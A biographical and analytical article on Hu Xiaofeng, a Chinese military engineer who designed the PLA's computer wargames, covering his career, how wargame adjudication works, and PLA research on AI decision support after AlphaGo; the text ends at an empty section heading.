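# Hu Xiaofeng: designer of the Chinese military's computer wargames and writer on AI in command

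## Education, posts and honours

Hu Xiaofeng (胡晓峰) is a Chinese military engineer and a professor at the National Defense University in Beijing. He led the design of the first large computer wargames of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and held the rank of major general, the lowest of the PLA's general ranks. After the AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, Hu wrote about how far machines could help commanders make decisions. In January 2025 he and a colleague, Rong Ming, published an article in the PLA's newspaper on war and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking).

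Hu studied at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which teaches science and engineering. He made his career at the similarly named National Defense University (NDU), which trains senior commanders. Deng Xiaoping created NDU in 1985 by merging three older academies. It sits directly under the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA and is chaired by Xi Jinping. Wang and Chang's *A Study on the PRC's National Defense University* (2013) reported that more than 2,000 middle-ranking and senior officers passed through each year, along with some thirty provincial and ministerial officials, and that over 95 per cent of the PLA's commanders at corps level and above had trained there. A wargame that NDU adopts for its teaching can therefore reach much of the high command.

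In a computer wargame, people give orders to simulated forces and software determines what happens when those forces meet, a step called adjudication. Hsieh (2023), in *美中的科技競爭與兩用技術*, a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, described two types of computer wargame, both of which rely on computer-generated forces. One comes from board games and is used mainly to train people to make military decisions. The other comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how best to use forces and resources. Analysts run a model that includes chance, then compare plans using the resulting statistics. The PLA last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam, and Hsieh attributed its heavy investment in these systems to that lack of combat experience.

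In PLA doctrine, informatization (信息化) means building military power on information and communications technology, and intelligentization (智能化) is the next stage, in which AI takes part in weapons, planning and command. According to Elsa Kania (2025), an American specialist on the PLA, Chinese strategists see intelligentization as a continuation of a military revolution that began in the 1990s. In the earlier phase they mostly studied the United States and its allies in order to catch up, but they see AI, above all its use for command decisions, as a chance to challenge American and NATO dominance. The newer term gained official weight in October 2017, when Xi told the Party Congress that the PLA should speed up military intelligentization (Kania, *Learning Without Fighting*, China Brief, 2019). Kania described this form of warfare as still evolving, while Chang, in *A Study of the Transformation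 in PLA Wargaming*, an article in a Taiwanese naval journal, treated the PLA as having already moved from informatization to intelligentization.

### From Changsha to Beijing

Most of the English-language information about Hu's early career comes from one short article, *The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming*, which Dean Cheng, then a China specialist at the Heritage Foundation in Washington, published in War on the Rocks in February 2015. Cheng worked from Chinese news reports and hedged many of his claims with words like "seems" and "reportedly", some more than others.

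The dates of Hu's schooling are not given, but he was among the first students to enter military education after China revived its national entrance examination, which had lapsed during the Cultural Revolution. The examination resumed in December 1977 and the first successful candidates enrolled early in 1978, so Hu probably began his studies then or soon after. He went to the newly re-established NUDT, where he was one of the first students in the department of systems engineering and mathematics. Systems engineering means designing and running a large undertaking as a whole instead of part by part. Cheng called this Qian Xuesen's department, after the scientist whom Chinese accounts credit as the father of the country's nuclear and space programmes. He described Hu's academic pedigree as "impeccable" because of the link with Qian, but did not claim that Qian taught Hu in person.

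Officers with this training were scarce. Mao Zedong had distrusted military professionalism as a possible rival to Party control, and many of the PLA's academies closed during the Cultural Revolution. When they reopened under Deng, they at first gave officers little more than a basic general education. Not until 1979 did China set up its first research organisation for operational planning analysis, the application of industrial methods to military problems. Cheng wrote that there are "indications" that Hu worked extensively on military information systems after graduating, but named no posts or projects. This leaves almost no detail about Hu's career from student days to 1997, a period of nearly two decades.

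After the Gulf War of 1990–91, the PLA's leaders concluded that they had prepared for the wrong kind of war and put more money and attention into studying future wars. This effort included computer wargaming, which by Cheng's account was in poor shape. The staff college at Shijiazhuang, the military region headquarters and possibly the service headquarters each ran their own computer wargaming centre, and their games had little in common. Nobody had settled whether programmers or officers should be in charge.

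In 1997 Hu moved from NUDT to NDU to take over the PLA's computer wargaming. Cheng wrote that Hu "seems to have been transferred", "reportedly" by order of the CMC itself. Any such order could mean that the military leadership picked Hu out by name, or it could be the paperwork required for any transfer between two major PLA institutions. Cheng leaned towards the first reading, writing that Hu had caught the attention of senior leaders, who believed that Chinese wargaming would have to draw on systems engineering. Hu was both an engineer and a career soldier, which would have suited a programme in which the choice between the two professions was unresolved, although Cheng did not make that connection.

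Despite support from the top, Hu apparently struggled at first to find enough capable people to write the software. Then in 1999 the PLA combined its scattered warfighting laboratories and wargaming projects into a single organisation at NDU, with one training information system. It made Hu chief designer and what Cheng called "subject matter leader", probably a translation of *xueke daitouren*, the usual Chinese term for the senior academic who leads a field at an institution. If so, Hu was in charge of the research as well as the engineering. His post covered the PLA's whole laboratory programme. His team produced its first wargames in the early 2000s, and in 2007 he apparently began work on a system to link the strategic and campaign levels of war.

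Kania's 2019 article for China Brief also described Major General Hu as leading NDU's advances in wargaming. Kania cited Cheng's article for NDU's leading role in the field, so this is weaker confirmation than an independent account would be. Kania added that in 2019 Hu was bringing AI into wargames and looking at new forms of decision support, meaning software that assesses a situation or compares plans but leaves the decision to the commander.

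### The department and the college

Academic papers are more reliable here than the press reports because they give an affiliation and a date. Two from 2016 place Hu in NDU's Department of Information Operations and Command Training (信息作战与指挥训练教研部). *Wargaming* (Hu and Luo, 2016) gives the department's address as Beijing. *Challenges and trends in intelligent military information system* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2016) lists five authors, all from the department, with Hu third.

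The last three characters of the department's name, *jiaoyanbu*, mean a teaching and research department, the standard unit of a Chinese military academy. Its staff teach courses to officers and do research in the same subject. The rest of the name refers to information operations (the fight over networks, sensors and communications) and the training of commanders. In their 2016 paper, Hu and Luo drew on experience of developing wargame systems, organising exercises and managing the engineering. In another paper that year, Guo and colleagues used data from NDU's own wargame exercises to train software to judge threats and to tell which side was better placed. The exercises that taught officers thus also supplied material for research. Guo's paper, which appeared in an open journal, lists six grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research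 in the country's universities, so work with a plainly military purpose drew on civilian money.

Hu's affiliation had changed by 2025, when Rong and Hu published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. The translator of the 2026 English version, made for the discussion site LessWrong, listed them both at NDU's College of Joint Operations. In joint operations, the army, navy, air force and other services fight under one command.

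The PLA's reorganisation of its academies in 2017 very likely explains the change. That July it merged NDU with several other institutions, among them the ground force command academy at Shijiazhuang, the Logistics Academy and parts of the Equipment Academy. In a recruitment notice, National Defense University (2025) dated the new university's flag ceremony to 19 July 2017 and quoted Xi describing it as an important base for training people in joint operations. The college existed by September 2017, when it hosted a national forum on AI and wargaming. China Brief gave the college's English name as "Joint Operations Academy". The order of events fits this explanation, with the old department in 2016, the merger in July 2017 and the college by that September. But a document showing that the department itself moved into the college is missing, so Hu could have changed posts separately.

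Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the college's laboratory was in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province, rather than in Beijing. Shijiazhuang had one of the separate wargaming centres that the PLA set out to consolidate in 1999. The staff college that ran it appears to be the academy that joined NDU in 2017. If so, the merger put a former competitor of Hu's programme under the same university. This does not show that Hu himself moved to Hebei.

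### Rank and honours

Hu was a major general by February 2015, when Cheng described him as currently holding the rank, and Kania still used the title in 2019. In 2026 the translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* wrote that Hu "held" the rank, and the past tense may be deliberate. The first examinations after 1977 admitted people as young as their mid-teens, so someone who entered university in 1978 would have been at least in his early sixties by 2025, and most PLA major generals have left active service by that age. It is reasonable to guess that Hu has too, though a retired officer can keep a university affiliation. Neither Cheng nor the translator gave a date for Hu's birth, promotion or any retirement.

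The translator's short biographical note is the source for nearly all of the honours. In it, the translator describes Hu as a professor and senior engineer who has published more than ten monographs and received several National Science and Technology Progress Awards. The translator also writes that Xi, as chairman of the CMC, personally signed the order for a military merit citation, and that Hu's audio course on the science of war had gathered over 33 million plays on the PLA's professional education platform by 2020. The translator cited no sources for these claims, and was arguing that Western analysts had neglected an important article, a case that a decorated author helps. The details are specific enough to suggest that they came from an official Chinese biography, but that is a guess.

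The awards have the best support, because two writers working more than ten years apart appear to report the same ones, although both may have relied on the same Chinese press coverage. Cheng wrote in 2015 that Hu had received awards for advancing science and technology at the national level and in the military. The awkward wording reads like a literal translation of the names of two Chinese prizes, the National Science and Technology Progress Award and its military counterpart. Neither writer gave a year, a class of award or a winning project. The national prize goes to projects with several named contributors, so if Hu won it, he won it as part of a team.

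The translator is the only source for the merit citation. It can date from no earlier than November 2012, when Xi became chair of the CMC. The PLA grants merit in several classes, from a modest commendation to a rare distinction, and without knowing the class it is hard to judge how significant Xi's signature is. The audio course's 33 million plays is a large number for lectures on military theory, even in an organisation the size of the PLA. However, one listener can account for many plays when a course has many short episodes, and some of the audience may have been assigned it. The figure is good evidence that the PLA distributed Hu's teaching widely, but much weaker evidence of how many officers chose to listen.

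### Other people of the same name

The name Hu Xiaofeng is not rare, and several Chinese names are spelled this way in Latin letters, since *xiao* may be 晓 or 小 and *feng* may be 峰, 锋 or 风. A search in English will also return engineers, doctors and officials who have nothing to do with wargames. Searching for 胡晓峰 narrows the results but is not enough to identify him. For work from the 2010s, an NDU affiliation together with a familiar co-author, such as Luo Pi, He Xiaoyuan or Wu Lin, is nearly enough to identify him.

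Hu's earlier publications are harder to identify, because neither Cheng nor the translator named any from his years in Changsha. He was then working on information systems at a technical university, so a 1990s paper on a civilian subject such as multimedia computing might be his, but attributing it to him would require an NUDT affiliation and some further link. The name "National Defense University" can also mislead in an English index, because China, Taiwan and the United States each have one. Wang Kai-hung and Chang Ming-yu, who wrote the 2013 study of the Beijing university, taught at the one in Taiwan.

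## The wargames Hu built and the theory behind them

The PLA had wargaming software before Hu's team produced any, but it struggled to get people to use it. Dean Cheng, in War on the Rocks, named two of the earlier programs, "Joint 99" and the "Red Star System", and cited a PLA verdict that leaders distrusted such software, staff offices did not know it and units "don't wish to use it". Another PLA critique was that the games were clunky and that programmers and users coordinated poorly. Each centre also wrote its own games, so they did little for joint training, which the PLA wanted to expand.

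The software's origins were probably part of the trouble. The PLA had no counterpart to *Kriegsspiel*, the Prussian officers' game of the 1820s with its map, pieces, dice and tables of results, and American export controls kept US military wargames out of China. Hsieh explained that Chinese engineers therefore started from operations research. Their models suited questions about a weapon's components, or a duel between two aircraft or small groups, but were much less useful for training a headquarters or working out how the services should fight together.

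### Four systems

Military planners divide war into levels. The strategic level covers a country's aims and everything it puts into a war, the campaign level covers linked operations by large forces in one region, and the tactical level covers single battles. Hu's team began at the campaign level with "Whetstone" (also translated "Sword Sharpening"), a series of models for training commanders that apparently came out in the early 2000s. The models ran over an internal network, and Cheng called them China's first attempt at a computer-based campaign exercise for a whole war zone.

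The "Absolute Victory" series that followed was the first set of Chinese computer wargames at the strategic level, and it added economic and political elements. These are hard to model because the rules must cover not only the loss of a port, as in a campaign game, but also how that loss affects trade, public support and the choices of other governments. Cheng did not describe the rules Hu's team chose or date the series. Ruzic (2026), in *The wargaming signalling paradox*, put it in the mid-2000s, though the rest of Ruzic's account of Hu follows Cheng closely. Cheng was less sure about a third system, writing that Hu "seems" to have designed an "immersion style" networked game in which many players make strategic decisions.

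The fourth system, which Hu apparently began in 2007, was meant to link the strategic and campaign levels. In a linked game, calling up reserves changes a campaign commander's forces, and that commander's losses change the national leadership's remaining choices. In Hsieh's account of what is probably the same project, NDU's office for campaign wargames was assigned in 2007 to build a large system, reportedly finished a prototype at the end of 2010 and first tested it in June 2011, in an exercise of the Jinan Military Region. The PLA announced the system's success in 2014. Hsieh traced the decision to build it to two events of 2003. The American invasion of Iraq went broadly as a large computer wargame in Qatar had suggested, and Taiwan adopted an American wargame, the Joint Theater Level Simulation (JTLS), for its annual Han Kuang exercise.

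Hsieh also wrote that the PLA began building wargame systems only after 2007, which would exclude the earlier "Whetstone" and "Absolute Victory". Hsieh and Cheng may define a wargame differently. Cheng called the "Whetstone" products "command training models" and described 2007 as a renewal of the PLA's interest. Most likely, Hu's team had working products before 2007, but the PLA regards the later system as its first full military wargame.

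Cheng also reports that Hu's team visited several military regions, interviewed hundreds of officers and wrote more than ten million lines of code. Cheng did not say how the code was divided among the systems, and the number of lines is a better measure of labour than of quality. The interviews are more informative, because they addressed the complaint that programmers and users had worked apart.

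By 2013 the Chinese press was reporting tactical wargames in the military regions and games within single services, so the software had spread well beyond NDU. Some duplication may have remained, since Hsieh thought that the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute, might have its own campaign-level system. Linking the levels was still under study in 2021, when Hu co-wrote *Abroad Wargaming Deduction and System Research* (Cao, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of foreign wargames that covered games joining several levels and ways to combine separate systems. A common design standard followed in 2025, when CICC, a Chinese professional society, published *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system*, which sets out an overall architecture.

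### From an order to a result

The rules of Hu's systems are not public, but most computer wargames follow a similar sequence. In PLA games, Red is the home side and Blue is the enemy. Suppose a Red commander has to supply a garrison that Blue has cut off, and sends four truck columns there one after another along a coast road at night.

A staff officer enters the order at a terminal, and the software checks that the trucks have the fuel to carry it out and that the bridges can bear their weight. The game clock then advances in short steps, perhaps ten minutes each. At every step the software moves each column as far as its speed, the road and the darkness allow. It works out which Blue drones or radars could see a column, given the distance, hills and weather, and may draw a random number to decide whether any of them detects it.

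If Blue spots a column and fires, the software must adjudicate, or determine the result. Hsieh distinguished two methods. Under fixed adjudication, the same forces in the same conditions always suffer the same losses. Many commercial games use Lanchester's laws for this, equations in which each side's losses depend on the other's numbers and effectiveness. Random adjudication, known as the Monte Carlo method, draws a random number for each uncertain event. A missile with a 60 per cent chance of destroying its target succeeds in about six runs out of ten.

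Each side receives only part of the result. Red's headquarters may learn that the second column has stopped answering its radio, but not why. Blue may see a fire on the road without knowing whether it hit trucks or decoys. In Go, by contrast, both players see the whole board. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, a Chinese review of decision-making software by Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), also points to the two sides' unequal positions, the randomness and the high-risk decisions in wargames.

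After a game, instructors can replay the record and compare what the commander believed at a given moment with what was true. According to Cheng, PLA writers wanted to use games to identify the most important decisions in a campaign and to judge whether each was right, without bias or regard to personal relationships.

### The same plan run a thousand times

Wargames can also help staff choose between plans. *Creating Victorious Condition*, by two Taiwanese officers, Tu and Yu, places gaming and simulation third in a five-step decision process. Staff assess the crisis, draft possible actions for both sides, run the game, and compare the options. The commander then decides and gives the order.

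The convoy shows what the game adds. All the numbers here are invented. The garrison needs at least three of the four columns. Blue has a 50 per cent chance of spotting each column and a 60 per cent chance of destroying any column it spots, so each column has a 30 per cent chance of destruction (0.5 × 0.6) and a 70 per cent chance of arriving. If what happens to one column has no effect on the others, a thousand runs of the same plan would give roughly these results:

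| Columns that arrive | Runs out of 1,000 | Garrison supplied? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 240 | Yes |
| 3 | 410 | Yes |
| 2 | 265 | No |
| 1 | 75 | No |
| 0 | 10 | No |

The plan succeeds in about 65 per cent of runs. On average 2.8 columns arrive. A game with fixed adjudication that tracked only this average would report 2.8 columns every time and mark the plan as a failure, because the plan needs three. The spread of results also shows that one column or none gets through in about one run in twelve, a risk the average hides. The commander can test another road or a later start under the same assumptions to see whether the odds improve, but no number of runs can show which row of the table would occur on the real night.

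The answer also depends on the inputs. If Blue has more drones than Red's intelligence officers think, and spots each column 80 per cent of the time, the plan's chance of success falls from 65 to 34 per cent. Running the original game more often would not expose the mistake. A thousand runs give the 65 per cent figure to within about three percentage points, and a million runs to within about a tenth of a point, but both sets of runs would still give Blue too few drones.

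A large staff exercise with people playing both sides can take days and may happen only once, so the players see just one random outcome from the table. A commander whose four columns all arrive may have had a poor plan and good luck. Hsieh inferred that NDU's system was mainly a training tool, built because the PLA wanted its own JTLS. If so, the PLA would have used it mainly to practise decisions, and may seldom have used it to produce statistics like these.

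### War as a complex system

A complex system has many interacting parts, and nobody can predict its behaviour by studying the parts one at a time. Hu and Luo argued in 2016 that such systems need their own kind of management and that wargaming can provide decision support suited to it.

A small change to the convoy example shows why interaction matters. Blue still starts with a 50 per cent chance of spotting a column, but once it has spotted one, it sends more drones to the coast road, and its chance of spotting each later column rises to 80 per cent. This reduces the plan's chance of success from 65 per cent to 48 per cent. An analyst can still calculate this because Blue follows one known rule. A real opponent could also blow up a bridge, attack the garrison directly or let the first column pass to catch the other three, and Red could respond to each of these moves. The analyst would soon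 run out of reactions to list, but a human opponent in a wargame can think of others.

The US military had reached a similar view after operations research worked badly in analysing the Vietnam War, and it returned to traditional wargaming in the late 1970s. In 1980, by Hsieh's account, the Pentagon hired civilian game designers, including James Dunnigan, whose board game about a NATO division became the prototype for a computer model. Developers later combined that model with methods from operations research to make JTLS. Wargaming and calculation complement each other in a computer wargame, which needs calculation to adjudicate every engagement and human players to make the choices that the equations don't determine.

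Complexity also counts against relying on a wargame's results. If small changes and unexpected reactions can change the outcome of a campaign, a simplified model will miss some of them, and the players will think of only a few of the moves available to a real enemy. This objection does not defeat Hu and Luo's claim, because they described wargaming as auxiliary support for decisions, which is a more modest claim than saying it can forecast who will win.

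Three books attributed to Hu suggest that he gave the subject sustained attention: 战争工程论 (*On War Engineering*), 战争科学论 (*On the Science of War*) and 战争复杂系统仿真分析与实验 (*Simulation Analysis and Experiments on War as a Complex System*). The attributions are unconfirmed, and the titles alone are weak evidence of what the books argue. The idea of engineering war in the first title resembles a wider PLA ambition. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, wrote in *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory* that the PLA hopes to use wargaming to "design" future warfare as well as to prepare for it.

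By 2021 Hu was applying similar ideas to the software itself. Chen wrote in *How Chinese military science is looking to nature to design war games* that wargames had traditionally treated war as a physical process, and that this approach worked less well as operations grew more complex. Hu and his colleagues wanted a system that would keep changing with the outside world and include things such as social media and power infrastructure. They called it a "living organism" and said building it would take continuous trial and error, because no mature technical solution existed.

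### How strong the evidence is

PLA writers claimed, among other things, that the newer systems allowed freer play, and Cheng reported their claims with care. Older games depended heavily on umpires' experience and prepared scenarios, and Chang noted that they often stalled when a player did something outside the script. Computer adjudication removes much of that problem because the software can calculate a result for any order its rules cover. It still cannot calculate one for an order outside those rules, and the organisers still choose the scenario and the forces. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the institution that built and bought the systems.

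Players can also inspect how the software reached a result. When one game reported heavy casualties, the organisers could display the algorithms behind the figure. This helps in a hierarchical army, because a losing commander has less reason to blame an umpire's favouritism. But seeing the algorithms does not show whether the figure was right. A Red player who inspected the convoy game's software would learn that Blue spots half the columns in the game, but not whether a real Blue force would.

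The evidence that the games improve commanders is weaker. A senior operations officer in the Beijing Military Region said that the systems would make training more realistic. An unnamed chief of staff from a group army, a large ground formation, said that the fog of war in the games had thoroughly changed how commanders and their staffs thought. Both were users quoted in the Chinese press. A better test would be to give similar headquarters different amounts of wargame training and then compare their decisions in an unfamiliar live exercise, but no such comparison for Hu's systems is public.

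Combat would test the models more severely, but the PLA has no recent experience of it. Hsieh doubted that Chinese systems could match American ones that dozens of countries had used and checked over more than thirty years. Ruzic, who works for the arms company BAE Systems, argued that wargames represent physical combat fairly well, because armies have long records of armour, ammunition and fuel use, but represent morale and political will badly. This is a particular problem for a series like "Absolute Victory", which brought politics into the game.

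Chinese simulations from outside Hu's programme show how much results can depend on assumptions. Ruzic examined a 2025 study from the Beijing Institute of Technology, which simulated a drone attack thousands of times and reported that 27 drones had a better than 90 per cent chance of wiping out a defended force. The defenders followed fixed patterns and never learned from the attack. Jamming had a preset 20 per cent chance of destroying a drone that entered its zone, and machine guns had a 10 per cent chance. Hsieh criticised a simulated missile strike on an American carrier group for similar reasons, saying its results required conditions extremely unfavourable to the US side.

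Human opponents can bring in their own assumptions. The Chinese navy has a centre of specialists who play foreign forces, and in 2017, according to Ruzic, it admitted that its games sometimes became "Red vs. Red confrontations", because the players had the enemy use Chinese command systems and methods. This was not Hu's centre, but the same problem could arise in any wargame whose players know their own doctrine much better than the enemy's.

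Hu recognised some of these limits. In *Intelligent Wargaming System*, Hu and Qi (2021) reviewed the main problems of existing wargame systems and discussed the difficulty of modelling how people perceive and decide. They made testing one of four areas for upgrading the systems. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2021) also included testing and evaluation in their design in *Wargaming Eco-system for Intelligence Growing*. In the same journal issue, Si and Wang (2021) listed human-computer interaction and a more integrated architecture among the technologies the next large system would need, in *Challenges and Reflection on Next-generation Large-scale Computer Wargame System*. The PLA's earliest games had also suffered from clumsy interfaces and separate designs.

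Strategic games have the least data. In that issue, *Study on Next-generation Strategic Wargame System* (Xi, Meng and Yang, 2021) proposed modelling how opinion spreads through social networks and using machine learning to generate artificial examples of strategic decisions, because real ones are scarce. These examples can give a model more training data, but no new evidence of how a government would behave in a war that has not happened.

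## What Hu drew from AlphaGo about machines in command

In Hu's wargames, software moved the forces and adjudicated, while officers judged the situation and decided what to do. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, made it plausible that software could do some of the officers' work too. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (Tian, 2016) noted that many people had expected Go programs to need another 10 to 30 years to match top professionals. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie by three games to none, AI Business reported.

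### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. There are far too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to follow them all to the end. AlphaGo dealt with this by using two neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting their internal settings to fit examples.

The policy network proposed moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves by skilled players until it could predict a player's next move 57 per cent of the time, up from the previous record of 44 per cent, according to Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*. AlphaGo then improved by trial and error in thousands of games against its own networks, a method called self-play. The value network estimated which side was winning in a given position.

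A search procedure combined the policy and value networks. In a made-up example where a player has 200 legal moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 1.6 billion sequences. If the policy network keeps only the five most promising moves at each turn, 625 sequences remain. The value network then scores the position at the end of each sequence, so the program does not have to play each game to the end.

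### Why the PLA held seminars about a board game

The PLA had usually learned from other countries' wars, but Kania (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol had influenced its thinking about AI. Lee's defeat led to high-level seminars and symposiums. PLA strategists took the match as evidence that AI could handle analysis and planning as complex as war requires, and might do it better than people. They also noticed that AlphaGo had found tactics that human players had not. Some expected combat to become so fast that waiting for a human decision would be a handicap.

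In April 2016 the journal China Military Science published a summary of a workshop on the Lee Sedol match and the use of AI in command. Hu is not confirmed to have spoken there. The National Interest's *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race* listed him among the influential academics at the first conferences and workshops on the subject, but did not link him to a specific meeting.

The PLA was interested in software that could advise commanders before AlphaGo appeared. Its main foreign example was Deep Green, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Beyond Chess* (2008), from USC's Information Sciences Institute, described the institute's $5.9 million share of the work, which aimed to anticipate enemy moves and prepare options before a commander needed them. *A Study on Impact of "Deep Green" on Command and Control* (2013), by Zhou, Huang and Huang at NUDT, where Hu had studied, explained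 that Deep Green would build simulation into the command system and run it during an operation. In the convoy example, such software would keep simulating Blue's possible moves while the trucks were on the road, and could have a second route ready before Blue attacked the first.

The National Interest reported that Hu had studied Deep Green extensively. It also reported signs that PLA researchers were experimenting with a similar system, but did not connect Hu with those experiments.

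### Software that judges a battle

Hu's first known paper on the subject after the Lee Sedol match was the one he wrote with Guo, He and two others. The journal received it on 30 June 2016, less than four months after the match. Guo and colleagues argued that military information systems had made linked forces much more effective, but that the systems' weakness at understanding, reasoning and making decisions was now holding up progress. They used Deep Green to show how far the technology had come and where it fell short. They saw an opportunity in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which AlphaGo used.

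They tested it on NDU's exercise records, using it to judge threats and assess the situation, which here meant judging which side had the advantage. AlphaGo's value network made much the same assessment in Go.

AlphaGo, however, learned from the same game it later played. A network trained on exercise records learns from a simulation, including its mistaken assumptions, but a commander would want to use the network in a war. Guo and colleagues described their results as preliminary and as a sign of potential value.

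*Military Intelligent Decision Support Systems Based on Deep Learning*, by Zhang and Cao (2018) of NDU's College of Joint Operations, also started from AlphaGo's success and presented deep learning as a new approach to decision support. Hu was listed at the same college by 2025.

### The 2017 argument

Hu compared wargaming with Go in *AlphaGo's Breakthrough and Challenges of Wargaming*, written with He Xiaoyuan and Tao Jiuyang for the journal Science & Technology Review (科技导报). According to a summary by Yin and colleagues, the paper says a wargame consists of the people taking part, a simulated battlefield with its forces, and a staff that directs the exercise. The hardest thing to simulate is intelligent human behaviour, which requires understanding the battlefield situation and deciding correctly what to do next. Hu and his co-authors concluded that wargaming had to overcome a bottleneck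 in situation assessment. They thought AlphaGo's methods offered a new opportunity, and they suggested possible ways to build software that could understand a situation and make its own decisions.

The paper also listed five difficulties in terse Chinese phrases: turning the false into the true, the coarse into the fine, the dead into the living, the still into the moving, and nothing into something. "The dead into the living" probably means replacing scripted forces with opponents that adapt. "Nothing into something" may mean producing plans that no programmer had written, but it could be read in other ways.

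The argument's weakest step is the claim that software must understand a situation before it can act well. AlphaGo played excellent moves without anything an officer would recognise as understanding. A wargame program might likewise learn which orders tend to win without working out what the enemy intends. This is a serious objection if the program can train on an accurate copy of the real task, as AlphaGo could. A program for use in war can't train that way, and its commander would have good reason to ask for its assessment of what the enemy is doing and why.

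Hu also argued that different levels of command need to understand different things. A battalion commander may need to know whether a ridge hides a tank company, for example, while a war zone commander needs to know whether an attack is a feint. Software that works well at one level may therefore not be much use at another.

Hu kept working on the problem. Yin and colleagues cite a 2018 paper he co-wrote on bringing AI into situation assessment and a 2020 paper on how software could learn to represent commanders' behaviour. In 2021 Hu and Qi called the modelling of cognition the most significant feature of an intelligent wargame.

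### How a wargame differs from Go

Researchers outside China were also asking what made wargames different. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reviewed which features set them apart from the usual test games for AI and which recent advances might suit them. Yin and colleagues, whose paper the journal accepted in September 2021, gave a more detailed answer by comparing wargames with games in which programs had already beaten top professionals:

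| Difficulty for a program | Go | Two-player poker | StarCraft | Wargame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long series of decisions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strategies that beat each other in a circle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Units that must cooperate | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal sides | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chance combined with high risk | No | No | No | Yes |

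StarCraft is a computer game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Poker gets a "no" in the last row even though the cards are random, because the row is about chance in the results of attacks and the heavy losses that can follow.

A wargame program sees only part of the battle, so it has to infer what its opponent has done. This problem overlaps most with Hu's concern about situation assessment. Hidden information alone does not make a game too hard for programs, since they had already beaten professionals at poker and StarCraft.

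**Chance.** Capturing a stone in Go always has the same result. In the wargames Yin and colleagues described, dice modify the result of every attack, so an attack may destroy a squad or do nothing. Lost units can't be replaced, whereas a StarCraft player can build more. The dice make learning harder, because a good decision can be followed by a disaster. The original convoy plan failed in about 35 per cent of runs, and a program that learned from only one of those failures might wrongly avoid the plan.

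In Go, players take turns, and each makes about 150 decisions in a game. StarCraft and wargames involve thousands of decisions, and many units act at once. Their actions take different lengths of time, so an artillery unit might fire several times while a tank company is still crossing a valley. If the attack succeeds, the program has to work out how much each unit contributed. Yin and colleagues noted that the usual methods for this assume that all units start and finish their actions together.

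Games usually give players roughly equal chances, but wargame scenarios often do not. Red may have a weaker force but better reconnaissance, while Blue has more tanks. Self-play works well when two versions of a program improve together, but a side that loses almost every practice game learns little about which of its decisions were better. Game theory offers a cautious strategy that limits a player's losses whatever the opponent does, but Yin and colleagues doubted that this would suit a weaker side, which may need to exploit the enemy's mistakes.

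AlphaGo's training started with millions of moves by skilled players, but records of expert wargame play are rare. A program can generate its own practice games instead, though this takes a lot of computing power. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, used 50,400 ordinary processors as well as specialised chips.

A finished game of Go has a definite winner, but success in a wargame is harder to measure. A program may get no useful feedback for long stretches, and win rates can mislead when plan A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In one test, players and experts therefore also scored a program on its use of weapons and terrain, its coordination, the quality of its strategy and its speed. Real command is even harder to score, because a commander who holds a port but loses half the force may have won or lost, depending on what happens next.

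These obstacles come from Yin and colleagues, who summarise Hu's paper as centring on human behaviour and the judgement of a situation. They wanted programs that could play the whole game, and they described existing wargame research, including Hu's, as more concerned with realistic simulation and with helping human commanders. Helping is easier, because an officer can check a warning about a hidden tank company and ignore it if it looks wrong, whereas a program playing alone acts on its own mistakes.

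### Prophet against human teams

The first prominent Chinese test took place in September 2017 at the national forum on AI and wargaming that NDU's joint operations college hosted. China Brief reported that Prophet 1.0 (先知), a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, beat human teams seven games to one without human help. That December it beat leading teams three games to one.

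Twelve games is a small sample, but if the two sides were evenly matched, Prophet would do at least this well only about one time in fifty. Prophet was very probably better than these opponents at this game. The result's relevance to command depends on the game, and China Brief described the early scenarios as relatively simple land battles, with naval, air and cyber warfare still to come.

In April 2018 a program called Xiao Yi reportedly beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University by six games to two in a competition run by a Chinese rocket-building academy. Later that year universities, research institutes and companies entered programs in a competition where the programs played against people and each other.

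As of 2021, according to Yin and colleagues, the great majority of programs in these competitions ran on rules that programmers had drawn from experienced players' tactics, rather than learning to play as AlphaGo did. Such a program can win by applying known tactics quickly and consistently, without discovering anything new. Two published experiments with learning programs used much simpler battles between equal sides, one with just two tanks. Yin and colleagues knew of no published work that had solved the problems of unequal sides or high-risk chance events in wargames.

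The Institute of Automation reported progress with AlphaWar, which learned partly from examples and partly through self-play. In 2020 it passed a Turing test while playing professional-level opponents. This meant that its play could pass for a human's, but not that it played better than people.

Hsieh (2021), in *From Chess to Warfighting*, argued that AI must prove itself in computer wargames before it can contribute to military decisions. That is a reasonable minimum, because a program that loses to officers in a simplified battle is unlikely to advise them well in a real one. Winning is not sufficient, though, since the program may still fail when the enemy does something the game did not model.

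There is no evidence that Hu helped build Prophet. His 2017 paper appeared in the journal's twenty-first issue of that year, so it probably came out after Prophet's first win and is unlikely to have influenced that version. Yin and his co-authors, who worked at the institute that built Prophet, had read Hu's paper by 2021, since they discussed it at length in their own, but this does not show that it changed any of the institute's programs.

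### Command software in 2025 and 2026

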